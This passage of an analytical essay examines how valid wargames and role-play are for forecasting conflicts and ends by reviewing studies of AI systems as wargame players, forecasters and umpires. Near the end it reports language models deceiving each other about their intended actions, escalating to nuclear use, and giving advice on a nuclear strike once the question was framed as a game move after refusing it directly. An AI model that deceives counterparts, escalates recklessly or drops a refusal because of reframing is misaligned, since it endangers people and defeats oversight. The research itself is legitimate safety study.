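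1. The players acted as the real commanders and governments would.
2. The adjudication gave each move roughly the effect it would have in reality.
3. The scenario contained the things that will matter.
4. The staff played the game often enough to tell a better plan from a lucky one.

The number of runs mainly affects internal validity, which is how far the choice of route, rather than a quirk of the game, caused the result. The other premises concern external validity, which is how far the result holds outside the game.

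### Students in other people's roles

The best evidence on whether players act like the people they represent comes from experiments on conflicts that had already ended. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six conflicts that people were unlikely to recognise. He gave each student a description of the dispute and a role, such as union negotiator or finance director. The students then met in character and negotiated, usually for up to an hour, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. They matched their result to one of a short list of possible decisions. Other students, and experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice), picked from the same list after only reading the material.

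The role-players chose the actual decision 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the students working alone 28 per cent. Picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time. A follow-up paper, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), dropped one conflict and added three. The figures below are percentages of correct forecasts.

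| Conflict | Chance | Students alone | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
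| Syria and Iraq dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The water dispute is the closest to grand strategy. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. When ten groups of students role-played the dispute, nine had Syria release more water, which is what happened. Across all eight conflicts, the role-players' most common answer was right seven times and the game theorists' three times. Before hearing about the research, 77 academics, students and practitioners had guessed that game theorists would be right 50 per cent of the time and role-players 40 per cent.

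Specialists who gave their opinion did no better than the game theorists. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts in fields such as industrial relations, and 32 per cent were right. Experts with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less. Green and Armstrong suggest that conflicts are too complicated to think through alone, because the parties keep reacting to one another.

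A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009), students and naval postgraduates tried to imagine themselves in each party's position, without meeting anyone. The students were right 33 per cent of the time and the naval postgraduates 31 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for groups who acted out the roles. Taking another party's position seems to help only when other people play the remaining roles.

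Eight conflicts is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation for role-players doing better in all eight. If they and game theorists were equally good, the chance of that would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. The choice of conflicts is a bigger worry, since Green used ones he could easily get information about. Commentators on the first study suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds, so Green chose the three new conflicts to match types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy was 39 per cent on these, up from 26 per cent on the old ones, but the role-players still scored 63 per cent.

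The game theorists may not have used much game theory. Only 21 of the 558 Green first contacted sent in forecasts, and he found no sign that they built formal models. The comparison is therefore unfair to game theory as a method, but this doesn't affect the role-players' lead over chance. The lists of possible decisions are a more serious problem for anyone hoping to use role-play on a live conflict. For most of the eight conflicts, Green or his colleagues wrote the list afterwards, so it was certain to include something close to what had happened.

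Green's main defender, J. Scott Armstrong, was also not neutral, since he had gathered much of the role-play data in the first study. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) says he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper. With the editor's permission, he therefore told Green in advance that the journal would accept it if Green dealt reasonably with any substantive concerns. Armstrong also proposed leaving out the one conflict on which game theorists had done better than role-players, by 84 to 76 per cent, because nobody had played the consumers on the other side from the drug company's board. That reason is fair, but he gave it after seeing the results. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002), a reply to his critics, Green invited advocates of game theory to repeat the work, which would be more convincing than another study by the same team.

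These experiments support the first premise for disputes that a few parties settle with one decision. But a long-term strategy involves many decisions in succession. If role-players got each of five decisions right 62 per cent of the time, provided they got the earlier ones right, they would get the whole sequence right about 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵). Organisers could instead play each stage many times and continue from the most common decision. If the most common decision was right seven times in eight, as in Green's study, the figure would be about 51 per cent ((7/8)⁵).

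### Many amateurs or a few officials

Wargamers disagree about whether to use hundreds of ordinary players or a handful of officials. With hundreds of players, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a game and see which differences in the results are too large to be due to chance. In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two American weapons laboratories released an online game called SIGNAL, partly to run such experiments. Those who prefer officials reply that ordinary players don't know how a ministry works, which options its lawyers would rule out, or what a minister would be blamed for.

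Adding players reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct the error from using students in place of officials. Suppose officials would escalate a certain crisis 20 per cent of the time and students 40 per cent. A thousand students would give an estimate of about 40 per cent, double the officials' rate, with a margin of error of only 3 points. Ten officials would give an estimate that is right on average, but with a margin of about 25 points.

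Green's data provide a little evidence that the gap between amateurs and professionals can be small. In some sessions on the steel investment, he gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial roles to those good with numbers. Five of these eight groups chose the actual decision, compared with five of the nine groups whose roles were assigned at random. For the nurses' dispute, he also recruited two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither reached agreement in time, but both named the correct decision when he asked how it would have ended. Most of the student groups also got it right. Neither case involves nuclear weapons or secret bureaucracies, where an official's knowledge probably matters more. A sensible compromise would be to use many amateurs to find out which conditions change people's decisions, then repeat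 the most important comparisons with officials.

Even officials may behave differently in a game, where nobody can die. Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks players are usually too aggressive. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), he notes that they have no subordinates protesting about the danger and no need to save anything for the day after the game ends. In Cold War games, American players often lost their amphibious ships by leaving them exposed.

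In an interview held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a veteran of early nuclear crisis games recalled that the organisers had expected to push the two sides towards nuclear war easily. But after many games, almost nothing had happened at the headquarters of the American bomber force, which the organisers had particularly wanted to study.

The design of the game may account for some of this difference. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two sets of Cold War games at RAND in the 1950s. Players were quick to launch nuclear weapons in the mathematicians' version but held back in the social scientists' more realistic one. The article attributes the restraint to the emotions that realism aroused, though other differences between the two groups' designs may have contributed. If a change in design can reverse excess aggression, an analyst can't correct for it by a standard amount.

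### The carriers at Midway

In early May 1942 the Japanese navy held a wargame of its coming attack on Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific. In the best-known version of the story, American bombers sank Japanese carriers in the game, a senior officer returned them to play, and a month later the Americans sank four in the real battle. Writers on wargames often tell this as a story about arrogance.

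In *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, published in English in 1955, the naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya say that Okumiya, one of the umpires, threw dice for an attack by bombers based on the atoll. He ruled that nine bombs had hit and two carriers had sunk. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three, which left one carrier sunk. That carrier reappeared when the players moved on to later operations.

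Rubel cites no other source for the episode. Okumiya was at least describing something he had done himself, but he did so years after a disaster, and Ugaki, who had died in 1945, couldn't give his side. Historians have rejected another famous part of the book, the claim that the Japanese carriers were five minutes from launching a decisive attack when the American bombs fell. The reversal may well have happened, but people usually place too much confidence in the exact numbers.

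Rubel thinks Ugaki's side was right. The bombers in the game attacked in level flight, a method that had rarely hit moving ships, so the dice had produced an unlikely result. Correcting it kept luck from deciding a game meant to test what the two fleets could do. The battle supports him on this point. Aircraft from the atoll hit none of the Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers destroyed all four.

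According to Rubel, somebody at the rehearsal asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the atoll, which is close to what the Americans did. The question was a more useful warning than the dice results, and it would have been valuable whatever they were. The planners seem to have ignored it because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to write another. Rubel argues that they should at least have searched that part of the ocean more thoroughly.

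### Whose beliefs win the game

An umpire who throws out a freak result needs some idea of what a normal one looks like. In the Midway war game, that idea came from experience of bombing ships. Umpires have much less evidence to judge by on larger questions, and they may disagree with each other for the same reasons that strategists do.

Suppose an umpire believes a blockade has a 70 per cent chance of making a rival government give in, and rolls dice with those odds. Over a hundred games, the blockade works in about 70. The organisers could report a 70 per cent success rate with a margin of error of 9 points, but they would have measured only the umpire's opinion. If the real chance is 20 per cent, another thousand games won't reveal it, because the dice still follow the umpire's odds.

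Written rules don't remove the circularity if their author is guessing too. Rubel gives more weight to results from games run strictly by rules, provided the rules represent reality well. When umpires govern the game, they sometimes decide what situation the next turn needs and work backwards to battle results that would produce it. This can help with teaching or finding gaps in a plan, but he says such a game can't show who would win.

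Rubel watched this happen at the Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000. The scenario put the American side on the brink of war, and the organisers wanted to study fast decisions by commanders linked through computer networks. A few experts working for the organisers played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they decided quickly and aggressively, which let the commanders strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The report praised the speed that networks made possible. But real leaders might have hesitated for days, and the commanders' speed would then have mattered much less.

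Part of a game's result can escape the circularity. The umpire decides what a blockade does to the rival's economy, but another player decides how the rival responds. If ten players in that role all turn to a neighbour for help, the organisers have learned something they didn't put in. They could also ask several umpires with different views to rule separately on the same moves. If a plan succeeds only under umpires who believe blockades work, the organisers know they need to argue about that belief. The result depends less on any one person's beliefs if the plan succeeds under nearly all the umpires.

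### The list nobody can write

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop crisis games, pointed out that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him." Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) traces the remark to a 1987 essay in which he explained why games are useful. A strategist working alone can prepare only for moves that come to mind. An opponent will look for moves the strategist has missed, and may find some.

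This is a good reason to prefer a game to a written scenario, but having opponents only partly solves the problem. Officers who attended the same college and read the same briefing are likely to overlook the same things. Organisers also rule out some surprises in advance. They may leave out smaller countries, as the designers of Intelligence Rising did. Rubel notes that organisers sometimes forbid the opposing side reasonable actions because these would disrupt the planned course of events. Players on that side may then stop trying to win and make decisions they otherwise wouldn't.

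Some surprises can't come from an opposing player. American officers played a war against Japan so many times before 1941 that Admiral Chester Nimitz later said only the kamikaze attacks had surprised him. That is an impressive record for opposing players, although with hundreds of games played in different ways, some were likely to resemble the real war. An atomic bomb could hardly have appeared in those games, because in the 1930s no player could have known that anyone would build one in time. This problem is worse for long-term strategy than for a plan for next month, because more things that no player has heard of can appear in thirty years.

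### Twelve games without a war

Rubel says that most wargames take place only once. Even a dozen runs leave a lot of room for events that never came up. Suppose twelve groups play the same crisis and none of them uses a nuclear weapon. If the chance of nuclear use in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in twelve is (1 − *p*)¹². To find how large *p* could be before such a peaceful set of games would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, set

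(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 1 − 0.779 = 0.221

The twelve games are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent standard, with a chance of nuclear use as high as 22 per cent in each game. A government would hardly call a crisis with that risk safe. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent would take 59 games without nuclear use, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299. After a single such game, the limit is 95 per cent.

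All these figures are for the chance within the game. If the umpire discourages escalation, or the players find it embarrassing to start a nuclear war in front of colleagues, the chance outside the game could be far higher. The twelve groups also need to be made up of different people, because people who play repeatedly learn what the umpire will allow, and their later runs add less evidence.

Counting wins has a similar weakness. A plan with an even chance of winning each game would win at least eight out of twelve about 19 per cent of the time. A single game can be decided by one streak of luck. Rubel describes a class at the Naval War College in which a small fleet beat a larger one after scoring hits on about five rolls in a row, each with a 20 per cent chance. The chance of five such hits in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. One of the losing players complained that it was "a dice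 game, not a capabilities game".

Repeated runs can also reveal a danger that a single run would probably miss. In the late 1980s Armstrong and a colleague used role-play to forecast a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. According to Armstrong, the role-playing groups broke off the contract 42 per cent of the time, while people who only read about the dispute put the chance of that at 12 per cent. A single group would most likely have reached an agreement, but the real parties cancelled the contract.

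It matters that those groups were all playing the same game. Rubel criticises a large military organisation that tried to combine findings from many different wargames, giving more weight to those that came up most often. Its system mainly recorded the comments of senior experts, and the same experts tended to attend one game after another, so a favourite opinion could look like a repeated result. He also imagines two games in which a new type of ship keeps sinking. In one, the umpires are testing the ship's defences, but in the other they sink it to see how headquarters handles the bad news, so adding up the losses would give a misleading picture of how vulnerable the ship is.

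### Warnings that came true

The most famous arguments for wargames are two cases in which players foresaw a disaster and their governments went ahead anyway.

In the summer of 1941, about three dozen young officials, officers and company employees at Japan's new Total War Research Institute formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would win at first, lose merchant ships faster than it could replace them, and be defeated in a long war that the Soviet Union would join near the end. In late August they presented their conclusions to the prime minister and other members of the real cabinet. According to the journalist Naoki Inose's 1983 account, the army minister, Hideki Tojo, answered that this was only an exercise on paper. He said that Japan hadn't expected to beat Russia in 1904 either, and that wars are decided by things nobody has planned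 for. Tojo became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked the United States in December.

Tojo was right that luck matters in war, but he was relying on it to make up for a shortage of ships and oil. The players' strongest argument was arithmetic, like Grierson's count of ships for the Channel crossing, and didn't need a game. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, also doubted that Japan could win a long war. The game contributed by making people from different ministries combine their figures and work out what they implied.

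In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the Sigma games to test whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the war in the South. In the games, the North kept fighting and the American side moved towards sending ground troops. Senior officials, including McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, took part in the September game. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 and landed marines the same month. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) cites the journalist David Halberstam's account of such a role-play among its examples of successful forecasts.

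Sigma is the more impressive of the two because it concerned how an enemy would respond, which could not be learned from records such as shipping losses. But Americans played North Vietnam, and umpires decided how much damage the bombs did, so a defender of bombing could reasonably have said in 1964 that the result reflected the opinions of the players and umpires. Those opinions proved right, which is some evidence for the game, but how much depends on how often other games of that period were wrong.

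Nobody can work out from famous cases whether game results tell us something about the world. Suppose governments run 100 games before 100 wars, and the games are worthless because they predict disaster half the time regardless of the facts. If half the wars go badly, about 25 games will have given a correct warning by luck, and another 25 will have predicted disasters that never came. Historians looking for the origins of a defeat will find some of the correct warnings, but few people look for the games that wrongly predicted defeat before a victory.

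Warnings that leaders accept are missing too. If a president calls off an invasion because of a game, no war takes place to test the game's prediction. The stories that survive are therefore mostly about leaders who ignored good advice, which may make games look more accurate, and leaders more stubborn, than they are. Business stories have the same bias. Green opens his first paper with executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company, who role-played their competitors before a new electricity market began in 1999. They didn't believe the result and ignored it, at some cost to the company, and a manager later said it had "already foretold the future". Green heard this story while looking for evidence about role-playing.

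A fair test would require a list of all the games an organisation had run, with each game's prediction written down before the event. Military staffs could compile such a list, at least privately. They would then learn how often a warning from a game comes true, which they can't learn from the 1941 and 1964 cases.

### What Rubel thinks a game can teach

Rubel accepts that a wargame can't predict a war. He considers knowledge valid if it is useful for solving problems, and thinks most of what a game produces is "indicative", meaning it points to possibilities and likely links between causes and effects. Someone must judge whether those links hold outside the game. He recommends that analysts treat the record of a game as artificial military history, asking why each event happened and separating the players' decisions from the umpires' rulings. He doesn't count an event as a wargame if its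 record contains only what people said, with no plans, moves or results; insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table".

Some lessons need no such caution because the relevant part of the game is real. In one exercise on homeland security, officials from a state emergency agency discovered that federal help wouldn't arrive after a disaster unless they formally requested it. Another game showed that none of the American armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. If players send orders through a real chain of command, the delays and misunderstandings are real even though the battle is imaginary. Teams have run simple games of this kind repeatedly and collected sound statistics on how well commanders communicate.

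Rubel is most concerned about results that organisations don't want to hear, which he calls "whispers". In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that an American fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases in the islands along the way, but supporters of a direct dash from Hawaii had more influence until the mid-1930s. Rubel wants people with no stake in the result to analyse games and report their findings directly to senior leaders, before the leaders' own staff can soften them.

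Other wargamers have tried to list everything that can go wrong in a game. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) divide a game into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, participants, analysis and surrounding culture, and give designers questions to ask about each. They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided a game could realistically meet them. That definition helps designers, but a game can satisfy it without teaching anyone something true. For example, a game meant to win support for a doctrine could be healthy even if the doctrine is wrong. Weuve and colleagues acknowledge that a healthy game can do harm.

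Later, in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a working group of experienced wargamers looked at games used to deliberately mislead decision-makers. The group borrows three warning signs from research on scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three are common in wargaming. The group recommends that an independent board review each game, that one's own side be able to lose, and that the sponsor play the enemy and never umpire. Making sponsors attack their own plan is an especially good idea because it gives them a reason to look for its faults.

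The group's working definition of a valid game requires that the sponsor accept it as valid. The rehearsal for Midway met that condition despite its flaws. The group calls its definitions necessary but insufficient. However, acceptance doesn't seem necessary, since a sponsor may reject a game precisely because its warning is sound.

### Judging one player

A game can predict the world accurately even if none of its players is a good strategist. The extra accuracy of Green's role-players came from how they reacted to each other, and perhaps none of them foresaw the result. A player can also lose because of a weak role, such as the worried Chinese government in one of the AI exercises.

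Organisers could judge individual players by borrowing from duplicate bridge, in which many pairs play the same cards and each pair's score depends on how it does relative to the others. Twenty people might take the same role from the same starting position, each against a different group of opponents. Before every ruling, they would write down their move, their reasons and the alternatives they rejected. Judges who knew neither the players' names nor how their games ended could then compare the decisions. This would remove outcome bias and most of the advantage of a strong role, although the judges might still prefer players who think as they do.

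The organisers could also ask each player to estimate the probability of each likely move by an opponent in the next turn, and calculate a Brier score from the answers. The umpire's beliefs affect this score much less, because the opponent chooses the move. If a player makes 20 forecasts in a game, five games produce 100, which could be enough to tell a well-informed player from one who is guessing. Forecasts within one game partly depend on each other, so it may take more games, but still far fewer than the 153 plans needed to judge strategists by their successes.

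A player who scored well over many games, against unfamiliar opponents and under different umpires, would have shown a real ability to anticipate other people a turn or two ahead. Someone planning for thirty years needs that ability but also has to choose what to aim for, and in most games the organisers have already set the goal.

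## Testing the strategic reasoning of AI systems

Organisers would need a couple of hundred volunteers to have twenty people play the same role, each against a different group of opponents. If the player is a language model, they can copy it, clear its memory and start again from the same position. It takes 153 plans to tell a good strategist from an ordinary one, and organisers could test that many in days instead of fifteen centuries.

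According to an article in War on the Rocks, one reason to let AI play wargames is that human players differ in background, vary from day to day and lean towards action, and even a well-funded programme can't run enough games to separate these influences. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the best players are often too busy to attend.

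Running one model a thousand times, with no memory carried between runs, shows very precisely how that model behaves, but not whether it plays well. Finding that out requires some way of knowing the right answer, which can come from the rules of the game, later events or a judge.

### When the rules decide

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players run the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private, then reveal their written orders at the same time. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the human average.

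*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this was possible so early. It reviews 100 works on AI in wargames and sorts the games by how freely the players can choose their moves and how freely the adjudicator can decide the results. In chess, the rules fix both. In Diplomacy, players can say anything, but they talk only at a set stage and what they say never changes how the rules resolve an order, so a computer can score every game.

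This makes the result easy to trust but hard to generalize. Cicero could propose any alliance, but it couldn't invent a new kind of treaty or choose a goal other than territory, both of which are part of grand strategy.

### When events decide

Real events, rather than a game designer, determine the answers to forecasting questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares its professional forecasters with AI systems, or "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 season. A gap that small could easily be luck (p = 0.935).

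The score for a yes-or-no question is calculated by dividing the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots were 20.03 points behind, equivalent to giving 49 per cent to an outcome the professionals gave 60 per cent. The latest gap is equivalent to giving that outcome 59.8 per cent. Most of the gap had closed by the spring season, when the bots were 1.25 points behind. Wilson (2026) reported those results under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

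The best individuals are still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Even a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, for which looking up past data helps less.

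The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a proper competition instead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares the benchmark to a race that one side left two years ago. The Institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

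Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, none had clearly beaten that price and 442 had done worse. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A program that repeated the price would therefore have matched or beaten nearly everyone, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

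Open contests avoid both problems. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this result as a tie. By 20 August, bots were first, fourth and fifth in the summer cup. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

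Many of the people assessing this contest have a stake in it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and de Neufville discloses that he works with Preseen. Dan Schwarz runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, but he says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that no source of evidence is very credible on its own. The sources do agree, and Wilson's evidence has the fewest of these problems because people and machines answered the same questions at about the same time.

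Nearly all of these questions resolve within months. Schwarz says one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to AI on familiar near-term questions, but to have a huge edge in a world transformed by AI, where past cases are a poor guide. Schwarz expects AI to catch up there too, but admits this is hard to test. A strategist also needs to know what would happen under each of several policies, and only the forecast for the adopted policy can be checked against what happens.

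### Nuclear crises between machines

In an open-ended wargame, someone has to judge the play. When the American military first replaced human players in such games with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased. In 2024, researchers found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected them. According to Matlin and colleagues, they also made things up and broke the rules.

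Newer models play much more coherently. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

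The models deceived each other with some skill. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. At higher stakes, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents never adapted.

The models also escalated readily. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 past the level of escalation it had chosen. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

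Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 4. Eight wins out of twelve could easily be luck, so this ranking means little. The effect of deadlines is more convincing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four. In games with one, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance that none would be among the four without a deadline is

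C(8, 6) / C(12, 6) = 28 / 924 ≈ 0.03.

The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines. A player also has less reason for restraint when nothing follows the last turn, as Rubel noticed in people.

Payne also recorded how well each model predicted its opponent's next move, a measure that depends little on the umpire's beliefs. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (all-out war). But the models predicted mainly from past behaviour and could miss a sudden change. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat for the turn in which GPT-5.2 struck.

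In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a war. The escalation does not surprise them, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons while officials express their doubts privately. A model trained on published text would learn the threats and miss most of the doubts.

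This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict a human crisis. It matters less if the aim is to learn how an AI adviser reasons, but the results are still hard to interpret. No humans played the same game, so we don't know whether they would have used fewer nuclear weapons. The scenarios also encouraged boldness. For example, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again.

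Models may also behave differently in a game than when someone asks for real advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

### An AI in the role of Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had an AI play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The scenario began with Russia anchoring a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the five turns. The NATO players had half an hour per turn to choose a response by majority. The AI, which Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0", followed instructions that gave weights to Russian priorities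 and institutions and penalised escalation.

The AI combined different kinds of pressure well. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

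The players and four outside specialists on Russia then judged its performance. The specialists found it too logical, without the sudden, disproportionate moves they expect from the Kremlin. It never made a nuclear threat. It also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy.

Wolfe writes in one passage that the AI pursued long-term objectives, but notes in another that it was often unclear what the AI was building towards. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which had no visible connection to any Russian goal. The AI was asked for a short rationale but not for the alternatives it had rejected, so the judges couldn't tell whether such moves were part of a plan.

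The judges were also assessing how closely the AI resembled Russia, which is a different question from whether it played well. The same distinction applies to people who play presidents and chief executives.

Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, while Wolfe's AI never threatened to use them. The two games used different models, but the instructions probably explain much of the contrast, since Wolfe's penalised escalation and Payne's scenarios encouraged it. Neither game shows how warlike AI systems are in general. Matlin and colleagues warn that a few words of instruction, such as "helpful assistant" or "skeptical critic", can change a model's behaviour considerably.

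One review suggests that models are rapidly approaching expert level in strategic planning. It also notes that there is no standard way to measure a model's ability over long tasks that involve people. Without one, it is hard to use wargames to support the claim that models are nearing expert level.

### The machine as umpire

An organiser who wants thousands of open-ended games also needs an automatic umpire. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with the CIA. Snow Globe can write the scenario, play every side and decide the results. Language models are known for making things up, but in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) consider this "hallucination with purpose" useful in an umpire, because an umpire has to produce results nobody planned for.

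Human umpires also invent results, but they draw on experience that others can question. In tests of Snow Globe, a small model, Mistral 7B, kept steering towards negotiation even when its character would not have negotiated. A larger model did this less. If a model with that tendency were the umpire, negotiation might succeed more often than it should, no matter how many games were run.

People stayed in charge in the trials at the US Army War College. In the first, students planned a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the staff uploaded both sides' plans, some ten pages long, to a language model that recommended an outcome. War Room reports that the staff gave the model no criteria, so it generated its own: the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well a plan combined different kinds of forces, and how it used allies. These closely matched what the college teaches,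 which isn't surprising because the staff had preloaded the model with course material.

A student could therefore do well by writing a plan that sounded like the course. This does no harm if the course is right, but the game can't show whether it is. The umpires also repeatedly needed facts, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours and how much ammunition there is on Guam. A model that looked up those answers would improve the rulings without anyone having to trust its judgement.

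The risk is greater when the AI judge and the player that wrote the plan are similar models. They were trained on much the same text, so the judge may rate the player's arguments highly for the same reasons the player chose them. Matlin and colleagues warn that AI judges make systematic errors and that models tend to agree with the people using them.

Suppose a model writes 100 plans and a judge picks the best. The judge's score for each plan is its soundness plus a bonus for how convincing it is. The two are unrelated, but plans differ twice as much in how convincing they are. The total then varies √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as much as soundness alone. The highest of 100 random totals is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's soundness is above average by about

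2.51 / 2.24 ≈ 1.12 standard deviations.

A judge who responded only to soundness would have picked a plan 2.51 standard deviations sounder than average. Because this judge also responds to persuasiveness, the chosen plan has less than half of that advantage, and a developer who trains a model on such choices will reinforce persuasiveness every time.

Organisers could reduce the problem by showing the judge only the orders, not the arguments for them. They could also use judges from several developers, although those judges may share blind spots because their training data overlap.

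### Could games supply the missing feedback?

A game that finishes in minutes would give a model feedback much sooner than real long-term strategy does. Developers could reward the model for winning, as they already reward correct answers in mathematics and working code. But the model would learn whatever wins that game, which may not work in real strategy.

In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude escalated steadily and won all six against other models, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four. A developer who trained GPT-5.2 to win those games would probably have trained away its restraint. Payne suspects the restraint came from training on human ratings, though he can't prove it from outside the company. Whether restraint is a mistake depends on how real opponents respond to it, but the games tested only how two other models responded.

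Forecasting questions are safer as training material because the answers can be checked against what actually happened. Developers can use questions about past events to avoid waiting for outcomes, provided the model hasn't already learned those outcomes. This training could improve one part of strategy, predicting what others will do, without rewarding any particular policy.

It is unknown how far skill at games carries over to the real world. In the Freeciv tests, models that forecast well inside the game tended to forecast real events well too, but stronger models may simply be better at everything. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on strategy games and another copy for the same time on something else, then compare their forecasts of real disputes. Matlin and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the skill carries over, since game-playing agents can fail in situations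 unlike those they trained on.

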